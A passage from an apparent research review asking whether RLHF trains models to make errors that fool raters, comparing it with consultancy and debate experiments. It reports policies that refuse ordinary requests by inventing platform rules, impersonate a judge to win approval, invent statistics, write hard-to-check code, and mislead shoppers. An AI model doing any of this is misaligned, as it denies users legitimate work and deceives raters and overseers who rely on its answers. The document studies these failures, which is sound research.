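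Taken together, the two studies support the claim that judges do not become more accurate as a consultant gets better at winning approval. Accuracy fell with a credulous judge but stayed flat with a corrected one, so the studies do not support the broader claim that persuasive consultants make judges worse.

### Experts who argue for their own mistakes

In all three story experiments, the consultant argued for an assigned side. Kenton and colleagues' 2024 study also tested consultants that chose their own side. The consultant was Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the judges ranged from the much weaker Gemma 7B to Gemini 1.5 Pro itself.

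Kenton and colleagues first assigned the experts sides. On three tasks where only the experts could see an article, all but the weakest judge did better with a debate than with a consultant or no expert. Giving the judge the article worked best. On five tasks in mathematics, logic and general knowledge, where the judge saw everything the experts saw, debate still beat consultancy but was little or no better than letting the judge answer alone. On the ninth task, which combined text and images, consultancy did worse than every other arrangement, including no expert, although its gap from debate was less clear in significance tests.

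When the consultant chose which answer to defend, judges found it about as convincing when it was wrong as when it was right. They were less accurate when it mistakenly chose a wrong answer than when it was assigned one. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the questions explain the difference, since a consultant can be assigned the wrong answer to an easy question whose answer the judge already knows.

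Overall accuracy can hide how often judges accept a consultant's wrong answers. On the tasks with a hidden article, judges were more accurate with a consultant that chose its own answer than in a debate where one side had chosen its answer, because the consultant was usually right and judges usually agreed with it. In the debate, judges were slightly worse at accepting right answers and much better at rejecting wrong ones.

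Elasky and colleagues tested self-chosen answers again in 2026 with newer models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. Their judges could see the whole coding problem or logic puzzle, and the expert defended a solution it had worked out itself. The expert's speeches made judges more likely to agree with it, whether the solution was right or wrong. The pattern that Kenton and colleagues found in 2024 therefore also appears in newer models.

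### What later experiments changed

The story experiments differed from ordinary rating in that the text was hidden and the judges had no prior opinions. Later experiments with people relaxed both conditions.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) used claims about COVID-19 and gave the consultant a random side to argue. Judges' accuracy went from 61.4% to 60.0% with a consultant and from 63.2% to 70.1% with a debate. Consultancy also tended to raise judges' confidence whether or not they were correct.

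Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, used Claude Opus 4.5 as the expert on ten scientific and technical subjects that the public knows little about, such as mirror life. The expert had no hidden text. The human judges answered before and after the exchange, and about half of them started with the wrong view. Accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8% with consultancy, a change indistinguishable from chance, and from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate. The debate group started lower and had more room to improve, but it finished about nine points ahead.

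These results change what the early experiments seem to show. A consultant helped in the story experiments because even a biased expert reveals parts of a story that the judge hasn't read. Khan and colleagues' human judges scored 60% with no help and 78% with a consultant. In the two later studies, where people had their own basis for judging, a consultant who was wrong half the time did not make them more accurate.

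The evidence is less settled for model judges. In the same 2026 study, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop just short of statistical significance. This weakens the case for debate as a remedy when the judge is a model, but it doesn't show that a lone consultant is any more reliable.

Forced lying is harder to avoid, because both of these later studies with human judges still assigned the consultant a side, and the experiments by Kenton and Elasky that did not assign one used models as judges. *Confirmation bias* (2025) moved closer to RLHF by studying people with open consultancy, in which no side is assigned. It suggests that the usual lone-expert set-up could produce automation bias, the tendency to go along with a machine's recommendation. This is a more ordinary failing than being deceived, and a rater could show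 it towards an assistant that has never tried to deceive.

### Three predictions for RLHF

If RLHF is like consultancy in the respects that matter, the experiments suggest three things about trained assistants.

As training goes on, raters' approval of the answers should rise faster than the answers' accuracy, because $b$ rises along with $a$. Arnesen and colleagues' trained consultant is the best evidence for this, since its gains came with a judge that had been corrected for credulity. The prediction would fail if raters became more willing to accept right answers but not wrong ones.

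If RLHF works like consultancy, an assistant's convincing errors will leave out or obscure evidence. A typical one would quote clause 12 accurately and never mention clause 31. Both studies that sorted human judges' mistakes support this prediction, but their software marked which quotations were genuine, which made it easier for a consultant to omit evidence than to invent it. An assistant whose rater never checks quotations can do both. If trained assistants win approval mainly through invented facts or a confident tone, the prediction will be wrong.

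The prediction that both problems will worsen as models become more capable than their raters has the weakest support. Judges did worse with human consultants (74%) than with GPT-4 (80%), but with so few sessions, chance could easily produce that difference. Accuracy fell in Khan and colleagues' study partly because the judge accepted almost everything it was told, and Arnesen and colleagues found no fall. Still, the reasoning behind the prediction is hard to dismiss, because a more capable model can find more ways to win approval while the rater gets no better at catching them.

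## What happens when a model is trained against a judge that does not change

Most consultancy experiments measure a single conversation in which a consultant argues and a judge decides, and the next consultant is no more persuasive than the last. RLHF repeats this process many thousands of times, each time making the answers that scored well more likely. If a mistake that fools the judge appears in one answer out of fifty, it will barely affect the results of a consultancy experiment, but after enough RLHF training, the policy could make it in nearly every answer.

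### How training amplifies a rare mistake

The penalised objective given earlier has an exact solution, so it is possible to work out where training leads. For each question $x$, the best policy is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $Z(x)$ is the sum of $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ over all answers, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why this is the best policy, substitute it into the objective, which for any policy $\pi$ then becomes

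$$\beta \log Z(x) \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi^*(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

The first term doesn't depend on the policy. The divergence in the second is never negative, and is zero only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, model reinforcement learning with a KL penalty as this same reweighting, an idealisation that real training only approximates.

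Training multiplies each answer's starting probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, up to a common factor. If one answer's reward is 0.15 higher than another's, its odds relative to the other roughly double at $\beta = 0.2$, rise about 20-fold at $\beta = 0.05$, and rise about 1,800-fold at $\beta = 0.02$.

Suppose that the reward is the probability that a rater accepts the answer, and that the starting model gives three kinds of answer to questions like the tenant's. Right answers make up 60% and the rater accepts them 80% of the time. Another 38% are plainly wrong, such as a bare "yes" with no reason, and the rater accepts 20% of those. The last 2% are persuasively wrong, such as a confident "yes" that quotes clause 12, and the rater accepts 95% of them. All of these numbers are invented. The formula then gives:

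| Policy | Right | Plainly wrong | Persuasively wrong | Average approval | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 60% | 38% | 2% | 0.58 | 24% |
| $\beta = 0.2$ | 91% | 3% | 6% | 0.79 | 72% |
| $\beta = 0.05$ | 60% | almost none | 40% | 0.86 | 95% |
| $\beta = 0.02$ | 1.6% | almost none | 98.4% | 0.95 | 95% |

At first, training does what the developer wants by nearly eliminating plainly wrong answers and raising accuracy by half. After that, the reward can rise only if the model replaces right answers with persuasive wrong ones. The judge's approval rises throughout training, so a developer who could see only approval would choose the last policy.

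As $\beta$ falls, a kind of answer becomes more common as long as its reward is above the policy's average reward. Right answers have a reward of 0.80, so their share peaks when the average reaches 0.80. Here that happens at a $\beta$ of about 0.17, just after the second row of the table.

The rater is the same person in every row. This rater looks fairly discerning on the starting model's answers, and an assigned consultancy using those answers would give an accuracy of 78%, similar to that of the human judges in the story experiments. But the rate at which the rater accepts wrong answers, $b$ in the earlier notation, rises from 24% to 95% because the wrong answers have changed. A measurement of $b$ from one round of conversations is therefore a poor guide to the incentive later in training.

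Starting with a model that makes the persuasive mistake less often doesn't help much. In this example, the starting model makes it once in fifty answers, and persuasively wrong answers outnumber right ones once $\beta$ is below about 0.044. If the starting model made the mistake once in a million answers, which is 20,000 times less often, that threshold would only be four times smaller, at about 0.011.

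This does not show that real training must end badly. If the rater accepted the persuasive mistakes 79% of the time instead of 95%, accuracy would approach 100% as $\beta$ shrank. Under strong optimisation, the outcome depends on whether the best-scoring right answer beats the best-scoring wrong one, which is Roger's condition $c_c > c_i$. The example also gives right answers only one level of persuasiveness, but a real policy could learn to explain them better. We need empirical evidence to tell whether real judges have such weaknesses and whether training finds them.

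### Mathematics problems with a weaker judge

Kenton and colleagues (2026) ran the experiment on problems whose answers they knew, similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong school students. They trained a policy model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class against a smaller judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, and kept the judge's parameters fixed throughout.

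In the single-player arm, the policy reasoned in private and then wrote a solution. The judge read the problem and the solution and decided whether the final answer was correct. It judged each solution eight times, and the policy's reward was the share of favourable verdicts. The researchers used the known answers to measure accuracy but never to set this reward. This setup is repeated opening-only consultancy in which the consultant chooses its own answer.

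Working alone, the judge solved about 67% of the held-out problems. The policy started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

Reward then kept rising, while accuracy on held-out problems peaked at about 73% and fell. When the researchers rewarded the policy for matching the known answers instead, accuracy reached 77%, so the policy was capable of higher accuracy than it reached with the judge. The judge's verdicts also became steadily less informative, as measured by the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. On a task without known answers, a developer would see only the rising reward and couldn't tell when to stop training.

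The policy relied heavily on shortcuts in its solutions, used an authoritative tone, and sometimes wrote that the problem itself was flawed. Most strikingly, it generated commentary impersonating the judge or an opponent. This commentary appeared in about 90% of solutions by 30% of the way through training, and in nearly all by 60%.

In one example from late in training, a boss adds nine numbered letters to a pile in order during the day, and a secretary types whichever is on top. The task is to count the possible typing orders after lunch, given that letter 8 has already been typed. The policy answered 128 because it assumed that the secretary always types letter 9 first after lunch. But letter 9 might already have been typed, or might arrive after some of the others have been typed, and including those cases gives the correct answer of 704. The policy's solution also included remarks from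 an imaginary opponent who found no flaws and an imaginary judge who found the logic clear. The real judge repeated the argument and accepted it. The policy's instructions had mentioned an opponent who would look for errors, but this arm of the experiment had no opponent, so the policy wrote that part itself.

The judge's behaviour changed even though its parameters didn't. Its written reviews shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial, and it accepted claims that the solutions had not justified. Judges in the story experiments mostly erred because they never saw the decisive evidence. This judge had the whole problem and could solve many such problems, but it checked less and less of the reasoning.

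Several variations on the single-player arm indicate how general the result is. When the researchers weakened the judge by switching off its private reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than fifty words, the policy exploited it sooner. When they asked for solutions in short numbered steps, which should be easier to check, accuracy peaked lower and fell faster. Showing the judge two solutions to choose between didn't help either. With a trained critic, accuracy stayed near its peak.

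In another variation, which resembles assigned consultancy, the researchers told the policy to write convincing solutions with wrong final answers. Training overrode the instruction, and accuracy climbed to about the same peak as before. This fits Roger's case for open consultancy, in which the expert ends up on whichever side is more convincing. With the weakened judge, accuracy again fell after the peak. The reward first drew the policy away from deliberate falsehoods and later towards answers that happened to be wrong. The researchers note, however, that an instruction to mislead is a mild test compared with a learned tendency to mislead.

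Persuading the judge also generalised more easily than solving problems. With rewards based on the known answers, the policy did much better on the problems it had trained on than on new ones. With the judge's rewards, this gap was much smaller. Cutting the training set to a fifth widened the gap a lot with the known-answer rewards, but only a little with the judge's. Kenton and colleagues' intuition is that the judge's weaknesses are much the same from one question to the next, whereas mathematical skills are more specific to the question, though they say they don't yet understand the gap. If they are right, the policy could learn a habit from a few questions on which the judge is easy to fool and then use it everywhere, such as quoting one clause in a confident tone whether the question is about a lease or an insurance contract.

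In a summary of the work, the team hypothesises that strong optimisation against any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, will find and exploit its flaws unless something in the process prevents it. Every single-policy set-up they tried ended this way, but all of them used a model judge and competition mathematics, so the hypothesis goes well beyond the evidence. According to the closed form, the hypothesis would require that, on enough questions, some wrong answer scores higher than every right one and the policy has some chance of writing it.

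### Errors of the reward model and errors of the rater

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) had measured the same rise and fall several years earlier, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, when they trained OpenAI's GPT-3 models using reward models. Human judgements were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a large reward model in place of human raters and called its scores the gold standard. They then fitted smaller reward models to its choices and trained policies against these smaller models.

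The small model's score kept rising while the gold score rose and then fell. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence between the trained policy and the starting one, the gold score under reinforcement learning followed the curve

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \gamma \log d)$$

where $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ are fitted constants. The curve peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\gamma - 1}$. Larger reward models had a smaller $\gamma$, so the policy could move further before its gold score fell. More preference data helped too, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models were hardly better than chance.

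The KL penalty did not change the gold score at a given distance from the starting policy. It only made the policy stop earlier, much as if the developer had ended the run. The table of invented numbers can therefore be read, loosely, as the course of one long training run. Gao and colleagues warned that the penalty's effect might depend on their training settings.

Gao and colleagues' experiment did not test whether a rater can misjudge an answer, which is the problem that consultancy is about. The large reward model was the gold standard and correct by definition, so a policy could go wrong only by exploiting differences between the small reward model and the large one. Gao and colleagues say that overoptimisation could also arise because the labels may not match what people want, for example when a rater picks an answer that only appears to do the job, but they could not measure this.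 The 2026 mathematics experiment had no fitted reward model between the policy and the judge, so every wrong verdict was the judge's own error.

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the older design with newer models, and both kinds of error seem to appear in its results. The gold standard was OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, which scored answers from 0 to 9. The researchers trained smaller Qwen3 models to give the same scores, then used them as judges to train three policies on general requests. Some judges gave a score straight away, while the reasoning judges first wrote out reasoning, which they had been trained to do by imitating the gold standard's.

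Every policy trained against a judge that scored straight away learned to exploit it. Most reached the maximum score of 9 from the training judge while their gold scores collapsed. Larger judges, up to 14 billion parameters, delayed the collapse and allowed a higher peak gold score. Giving a 14-billion-parameter judge a marking scheme written by the gold-standard judge did not prevent the collapse, and neither did a KL penalty at any of the four strengths tested.

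Policies trained against the larger reasoning judges earned high scores from the gold standard too, but one of them, based on the small model Llama 3.1 8B, did so by refusing ordinary requests. When a user asked for 350 words on habits that lead to success, it refused, claiming that the platform prohibited such writing. It then added a marker to suggest that its answer had ended, a note praising the refusal, and an invented rule that banned exactly what the user had asked for. The researchers inspected more than 100 answers and found the same strategy throughout.

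One reading is that policies exploited the differences between the gold standard and the judges that scored without reasoning first, while the reasoning judges copied the gold standard so closely that exploiting its own mistakes became the easiest way to a high score. This is supported by the finding that reasoning judges that had not imitated the gold standard's thinking led to the familiar collapse. If the reading is right, policies trained against a more faithful reward model will exploit the rater's errors instead, and the developer's own measurements will no longer reveal the exploitation.

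The Llama policy's strategy also worked on a judge from outside the experiment. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, a public benchmark, GPT-4.1 preferred the policy's answers to those of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time, which placed it above Gemini 2.5. It did far worse on the benchmark's harder prompts, and the other two policies did not do as well on the benchmark. What Arnesen and colleagues' consultant learned in training had transferred only partly to a second judge, so such tricks may vary in how specific they are to the judge that rewarded them.

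Tests on existing answers also did not predict what would happen in training. A 14-billion-parameter judge that scored answers without reasoning first agreed with the gold standard slightly better than a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, at 87.8 against 85.9 on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement. Yet training against the non-reasoning judge produced the collapse, while training against the reasoning judge produced the refusals. Consultancy experiments that test a judge on one set of arguments have the same limitation.

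### From model judges to human raters

Some of what these policies learned would not work on a person. A rater who wanted an essay would notice if it was missing, and few people would mistake invented praise for their own opinion. Shortcuts and an authoritative tone are more worrying, because a rater in a hurry may accept them for the same reason the judge did. Kenton and colleagues say that a human overseeing a far more capable system might face different kinds of failure. They also expect persuasive errors to be harder to detect where there is no clear right answer, which would make competition mathematics an easy case.

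Human raters also learn to notice a trick after seeing it several times and can warn one another, whereas a frozen judge evaluates each answer with no memory of earlier ones. Developers can try to compensate by rewriting the judge's instructions. Liu and colleagues did so repeatedly, with rules aimed at the exact strategy they had found, but the strategy still worked on the gold-standard judge.

The policy also gets far fewer chances to test answers on a person. In the mathematics experiment, the judge itself evaluated every solution. In RLHF, people rate a limited set of answers, and the policy then trains against a reward model fitted to those ratings. The policy can exploit a rater's weakness only if the weakness shows up in the ratings and the reward model learns it. A mistake found in 2% of the starting model's answers would appear about 200 times among 10,000 rated answers, probably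 often enough for the reward model to learn how raters judge it. A mistake that occurs once in a million answers would most likely not appear at all, although the reward model might still overrate it by accident.

Aouad and colleagues studied how far a given number of comparisons can take a policy. In their theoretical model, the improvement in true quality over the starting policy is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

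where $\sigma$ is the spread of quality among answers, $K$ is the KL divergence the developer allows, $M$ is the number of comparisons, and $p$ is the chance that any given answer is relevant to the question at hand. The bound depends on $M$ because the comparisons carry no information about answers that never appeared in them. Once $K$ passes the logarithm, moving further from the starting policy cannot raise the bound and risks exploiting the reward model. Ten times as many comparisons justify only about 2.3 more units of divergence.

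In the experiments, which used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard and up to 300,000 comparisons, the best achievable score grew roughly as the square root of $\log M$, even when random noise changed about a third of the labels. The experiments did not include mistakes that all raters share, which more data cannot average away.

Developers can also collect new ratings as the policy changes. Under Gao and colleagues' curve, if the policy covers the distance $d$ in $k$ equal stages, with a new reward model for each stage, the final gold score should rise by $\gamma d \log k$, at least while $k$ is not too large. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tried four such rounds with small models. Overoptimisation tended to shrink from round to round, especially when each new reward model was trained on all the ratings collected so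 far, but some remained after the fourth round, and for most methods the gains shrank after the third. Continuing from the previous round's policy was risky, because a policy that had learned bad behaviour early often failed to unlearn it.

In that study, too, the ratings came from a larger reward model and were treated as correct. New ratings should therefore fix the reward model's own errors, such as scoring long answers higher than the raters would. They can fix a rater's error only if the rater notices it after seeing more examples.

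## Whether RLHF teaches models to make convincing errors

In the training experiments described so far, the judge was a model. To learn whether RLHF produces errors that convince people, researchers have to show people answers from before and after training and count how many wrong answers they accept from each set.

A rise in that count would be ambiguous, because a wrong answer can earn a high reward for three reasons. The rater may believe it. The reward model may score it highly although the rater would have rejected it. Or the rater may notice the mistake, or never look for one, and prefer the answer because it is clear or friendly. The rater is in the consultancy judge's position only in the first case. Better instructions can change what raters reward, but they don't help a rater who cannot see the mistake.

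### Three minutes for a story, ten for a program

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) report the most direct test in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. It covered two tasks and took about 150 hours of human judging.

The first task used QuALITY, a set of reading-comprehension questions about passages that take about 15 minutes to read. The policy chose between two answers and argued for its choice. The 35 raters, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, could consult the passage but had only three minutes to decide which answer was right.

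The second task used APPS, a set of programming problems. A program counted as correct if it passed all of the benchmark's tests for its problem, which averaged 34. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to judge each program and could write and run their own tests. In both tasks, raters earned more for correct verdicts and did not know which policy had written the answer.

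The training reward came from reward models and a rule, not from these raters. For the stories, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models, one fitted to human verdicts from Khan and colleagues' experiments and the other to users' choices on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models. For programs, they had too few human ratings to fit a reward model, so they used a rule that imitated the raters. In a pilot, raters had written about 2.4 simple tests per program, so the policy earned its reward by passing the two easiest tests in the benchmark. The rule's verdicts had a correlation of 0.59 with human verdicts, close to the 0.63 between two raters.

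| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | Wrong verdicts, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, verdicts on similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Stories, Chatbot Arena choices | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Accuracy barely improved in any of the three settings. The paper's abstract gives the increases in false acceptance as 24.1% and 18.3%, but these are percentage points. In relative terms, raters became about 60% more likely to accept a wrong answer.

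The last column covers only questions that the policy got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it failed cannot explain the rise. A few gullible raters cannot explain it either, since 71% to 90% of raters, depending on the setting, made more errors on the trained policy's answers. Story raters used the full three minutes for both policies, and programming raters spent slightly longer on the trained one, so laziness doesn't explain the rise.

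The published figures also allow a rough estimate of $a$, the rate at which raters accept right answers. If the policy's accuracy $q$ stays the same while approval rises by $A$ and the rate of wrong verdicts by $E$, then

$$A - E = 2q\,\Delta a, \qquad A + E = 2(1-q)\,\Delta b$$

For programs, $A$ and $E$ are almost equal, so $a$ hardly changed. For stories, if we assume half of the answers were right, $a$ rose by about 2 points with the Chatbot Arena reward and fell by about 10 with the other reward. Under consultancy, we would expect $a$ and $b$ to rise together. Only $b$ clearly rose, which is worse than predicted.

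When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded policies for matching the true answers, accuracy improved and false acceptances rose much less. For the stories, some of this difference is unsurprising, because that reward did not encourage good explanations and raters often marked themselves unsure. Still, the result suggests that the imperfect reward caused the increase in convincing errors, rather than reinforcement learning itself.

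According to the raters' comments, both the original and the trained story policies made up evidence, but the original's was sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant. The original policy also contradicted itself, in one case defending one answer at the start and the other at the end. The trained policy's arguments were more consistent and their fallacies harder to spot. On a question about funding for open-access journals, it invented economic statistics, which the rater cited as the reason for agreeing.

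Programs from the trained model had fewer helper functions and more tangled control flow, so raters gave up on following the logic and relied on their own tests, which the programs often passed. One program passed every test the rater wrote but only 27% of the benchmark's tests. The original model's program passed 58% of the benchmark's tests. It was clearly laid out, and its mistake was easy to find.

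Wen and colleagues also tried a detector that reads a model's internal activity. It had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but on these policies it did little better than guessing. This may be because a policy can become more persuasive without representing its answer internally as a lie.

These people were fooled when they made their judgments. They were paid to find the right answer, so a preference for friendly or fluent writing can't explain their verdicts. But they judged only the finished policies. The results would show that RLHF creates convincing errors in the way consultancy suggests only if the reward used in training also made the same kind of mistakes as a human rater.

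### A reward model that never saw the story

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, argue that the experiment by Wen and colleagues did not show that RLHF teaches models to make convincing errors. They had planned to build on the experiment and began by rerunning its code for the story task. The policies they trained each chose one letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. The starting policy that Wen and colleagues had released already chose B for 88.5% of questions. This led them to examine the code, where they found two main problems with the story task.

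The training software cut each story to its first few hundred words before passing it to the policy. Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o to check whether the shortened stories contained enough information to answer the questions, and it judged that in 86–88% of examples they did not. The policy could only guess on those questions, so it had little chance of earning more reward by being right.

During the policy's training, both reward models received the question, the two answers and the policy's argument, but no part of the story. They could score how plausible an argument sounded, but could not check a quotation or detect an omission. The reward model fitted to verdicts on similar arguments was not given the stories during fitting either.

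The programming task had a milder version of the problem. The software cut off the problem description in 30–35% of cases and limited solutions to 384 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). A model trained under that limit might learn to fit its solutions in by writing dense code, which is harder for raters to read. Chandna and colleagues did not rerun this task, but they would be somewhat surprised if these limits accounted for most of the effect.

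They reran the story task with the Chatbot Arena reward. This time they gave both the policy and the reward model the whole story, which required replacing Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, a newer model that can take in longer texts. They also had the policy reason before answering, and instructed the reward model to treat quotations as unreliable unless a program had matched them to the story. Accuracy rose along with reward, from 49% to 72%. In the original experiment, accuracy had gone from about 52% to about 50%.

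To see which change mattered, Chandna and colleagues kept the new model and instructions but cut the stories again and hid them from the reward model. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the story clearly made a large difference. But accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose, which means the reward hacking, as they define it, had disappeared even though the information was still missing. This is hard to reconcile with their summary, where they attribute the hacking entirely to the missing information. They did not test whether the new model or the new instructions removed it.

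Their definition of reward hacking is also narrower than the original claim. They require accuracy to fall as reward rises, while Wen and colleagues had claimed that approval rises without an improvement in accuracy. A policy whose accuracy stays near chance as its reward rises would fit the original claim but not the narrower definition.

The rerun also had no human raters, so it cannot show whether the wrong answers, the remaining 28%, had become more convincing. Accuracy and false acceptance can rise together, as they did under mild training in the previous section's invented example. The rerun is still good evidence that preference training can improve accuracy when the judge has the relevant text.

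Wen's team replied that the flaws were part of the design. Their reward model had no access to the article because it represented people who lack the time to check every answer against a long text, and earlier oversight experiments had also withheld the story from the judge. They added that popular training software often truncates texts and that many companies cannot afford to train on long ones. They still regard the deception of human raters as unintended because they never prompted the policy to deceive, gave it examples of deception or explicitly rewarded deception, though they accept that intention is a matter of degree.

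This reply justifies the experiment as a study of a weak judge better than it justifies the phrase "a standard RLHF pipeline" in the paper's abstract. Even a rater with three minutes can look up a quotation, as the raters in the final test could, and the judges in the earlier oversight experiments had software that verified quotations. Leaving the story out of the reward model's input also doesn't explain why the policy had to answer from a fragment. Chandna and colleagues say that the paper never mentions these restrictions. A table in its appendix lists the reward model's inputs without the passage, but it also omits the passage from the policy's inputs, so a reader would probably take the omission for shorthand.

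The accident is useful for the comparison with consultancy. If the right answers are evenly divided between the letters, a policy that always answers "B" defends a side unrelated to the truth. Its reward depends on how well it argues, and the judge of the argument hasn't read the story. This is close to assigned consultancy, except that the consultant has mostly not read the story either. If the original policies behaved like the reruns, Wen and colleagues had trained something like a consultant and then shown that it could fool people who had access to the text.

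The human results on stories still show that training on plausibility produces errors that people accept, but they are weak evidence of how often ordinary RLHF would do so. The answers that fooled the raters arose because the reward model lacked information that the raters had. The programming result is stronger evidence for the consultancy mechanism, because the reward had much the same weakness as the raters, who ran a few simple tests and trusted the outcome. The known defects also seem less able to explain the effect. However, the result comes from ten raters and one small model, and nobody has yet repeated it with the truncation removed.

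Chandna and colleagues regard it as clear in theory that optimising for human feedback gives models an incentive to mislead, and they say that this has already happened in commercial systems trained on users' reactions. But they question how strong the effect is when developers train on the judgements of hired raters.

### Indifference to truth in a simulated shop

Some errors occur when a policy has the right information but doesn't report it. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied this in a simulated shop. The title uses "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of speech produced without regard for its truth.

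The assistant in the shop sees a table of each product's features, while the shopper sees only prices and asks about a feature, such as whether a television has 8K resolution. The researchers took the cheapest product and varied the table, so that the product had the feature, lacked it, or had a blank entry. They compared Llama models before and after RLHF that rewarded the shopper's immediate satisfaction. For Llama 3 8B, the assistant claimed that the product had the feature in these shares of cases:

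| What the assistant's table showed | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| No information | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

More than 80% of the trained model's answers received the top satisfaction rating, but its "yes" had lost most of its value as evidence that the product had the feature. If a shopper initially thought there was a 50% chance that the product had the feature, a "yes" would have raised that chance to 88% before training, but only to 59% after.

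The researchers also measured whether training had confused the model. They asked it about the feature in a multiple-choice question and took the probability it gave to "true" as its belief $p$. They then compared this with what it told the shopper, coded as $y = 1$ for a claim that the feature was there and $y = 0$ for a claim that it was not. Their index of indifference is

$$\mathrm{BI} = 1 - |r(p, y)|$$

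where $r$ is the correlation between belief and claim. At 0 the claims follow the beliefs exactly, or reverse them exactly, as a consistent liar's would. At 1 they are unrelated. RLHF raised the index by about 0.29. The model's beliefs had changed much less than its willingness to report them.

This looks more like consultancy than the story experiment does. The assistant has the table, the shopper does not, and no rival salesperson contradicts the assistant. Because the training target was satisfaction, a preference for pleasant answers explains part of the reward, but not the harm to the shopper. Someone who asks for 8K and buys a television without it has been misled. Liang and colleagues found that evaluators made worse purchases when the assistant used true but misleading statements, which they call *paltering*. The estimated loss was 0.49 units of utility before RLHF and 0.89 after.

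These statements correspond to the lawyerly reply about clause 12 that never mentions clause 31. The second prediction from consultancy was that most convincing errors would take this form. In the shop, paltering became 57.8% more frequent and claims with no support became 55.6% more frequent, so paltering did not clearly increase more than unsupported claims. It exceeded them only in the harm it did.

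The figures for rhetoric are less reliable than those for product features, because a language model did the labelling and people asked to do the same job often disagreed. The shopping scenario also gives the model an unusually strong incentive to say yes, because the shopper cannot check anything. On a broader benchmark of 100 assistant roles, the same kinds of misleading language rose by only 8–10%, and on political questions by 4–10%.

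### Tone, length and quotations

Outside such experiments, a high rating for a flawed answer is harder to trace to one cause. Wen and colleagues cite *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) as evidence that people approve flawed answers when the wording is assertive. They cite *Who Answers It Better?* (Kabir and colleagues, 2023) as evidence that people also approve flawed answers when they are long-winded.

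If raters were asked about accuracy and took confidence as a sign of it, the consultancy mechanism is the most likely explanation for their preference for assertive wording. If they were asked which answer they preferred, they may have liked plain statements better than hedged ones. Either could produce the same rating, and training would reinforce the assertive tone in both cases.

Length is even more ambiguous. A rater may mistake a long answer for a well-researched one, or may want the extra detail. The reward model can also introduce its own error. In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Singhal and colleagues trained a policy against a reward model fitted to votes on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. According to Wen and colleagues, the policy produced long answers of lower quality. If the voters would have disliked those answers, then they preferred length only up to a point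 and the reward model exaggerated that preference. The consultancy mechanism was then not at work, because the answers fooled nobody.

When a rater accepts a quotation that doesn't support the claim, that is better evidence that the rater was fooled, because few people want such a quotation. In the story task, one question asked whether the Belphins, characters in a science-fiction story, were robots or an alien race. Both the original policy and the trained one wrongly chose the alien race and quoted passages. The rater of the original policy's answer objected that its quotation didn't show that the Belphins weren't robots. The rater of the trained policy's answer thought the answer gave the evidence needed. Both raters had the story open. Wen and colleagues give this as an example and don't count how often such cases occurred.

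Another possibility is that the rater had no real opinion. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out that people asked for a judgement often form one on the spot, influenced by how the question is put. In two RLHF datasets, they found that raters' inconsistencies leaned in particular directions rather than being random. For 18.6% of prompts, removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on whether content was harmful. Judgements of harm differ from judgements of fact, but the finding is a reason not to assume that every preference for a wrong answer reflects either a mistaken belief or a considered taste.

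### Claims that a rater can check

Preference training made answers more accurate in the corrected story experiment and less honest in the shop. A simple model shows how both can happen, even to the same assistant. Suppose that a rater checks an answer with probability $c$ and then judges it correctly. Otherwise the rater accepts it with probability $s$, which depends only on how convincing it is. Then

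$$a = c + (1-c)s, \qquad b = (1-c)s$$

and a policy that is right with probability $q$ wins approval at a rate of

$$qc + (1-c)s$$

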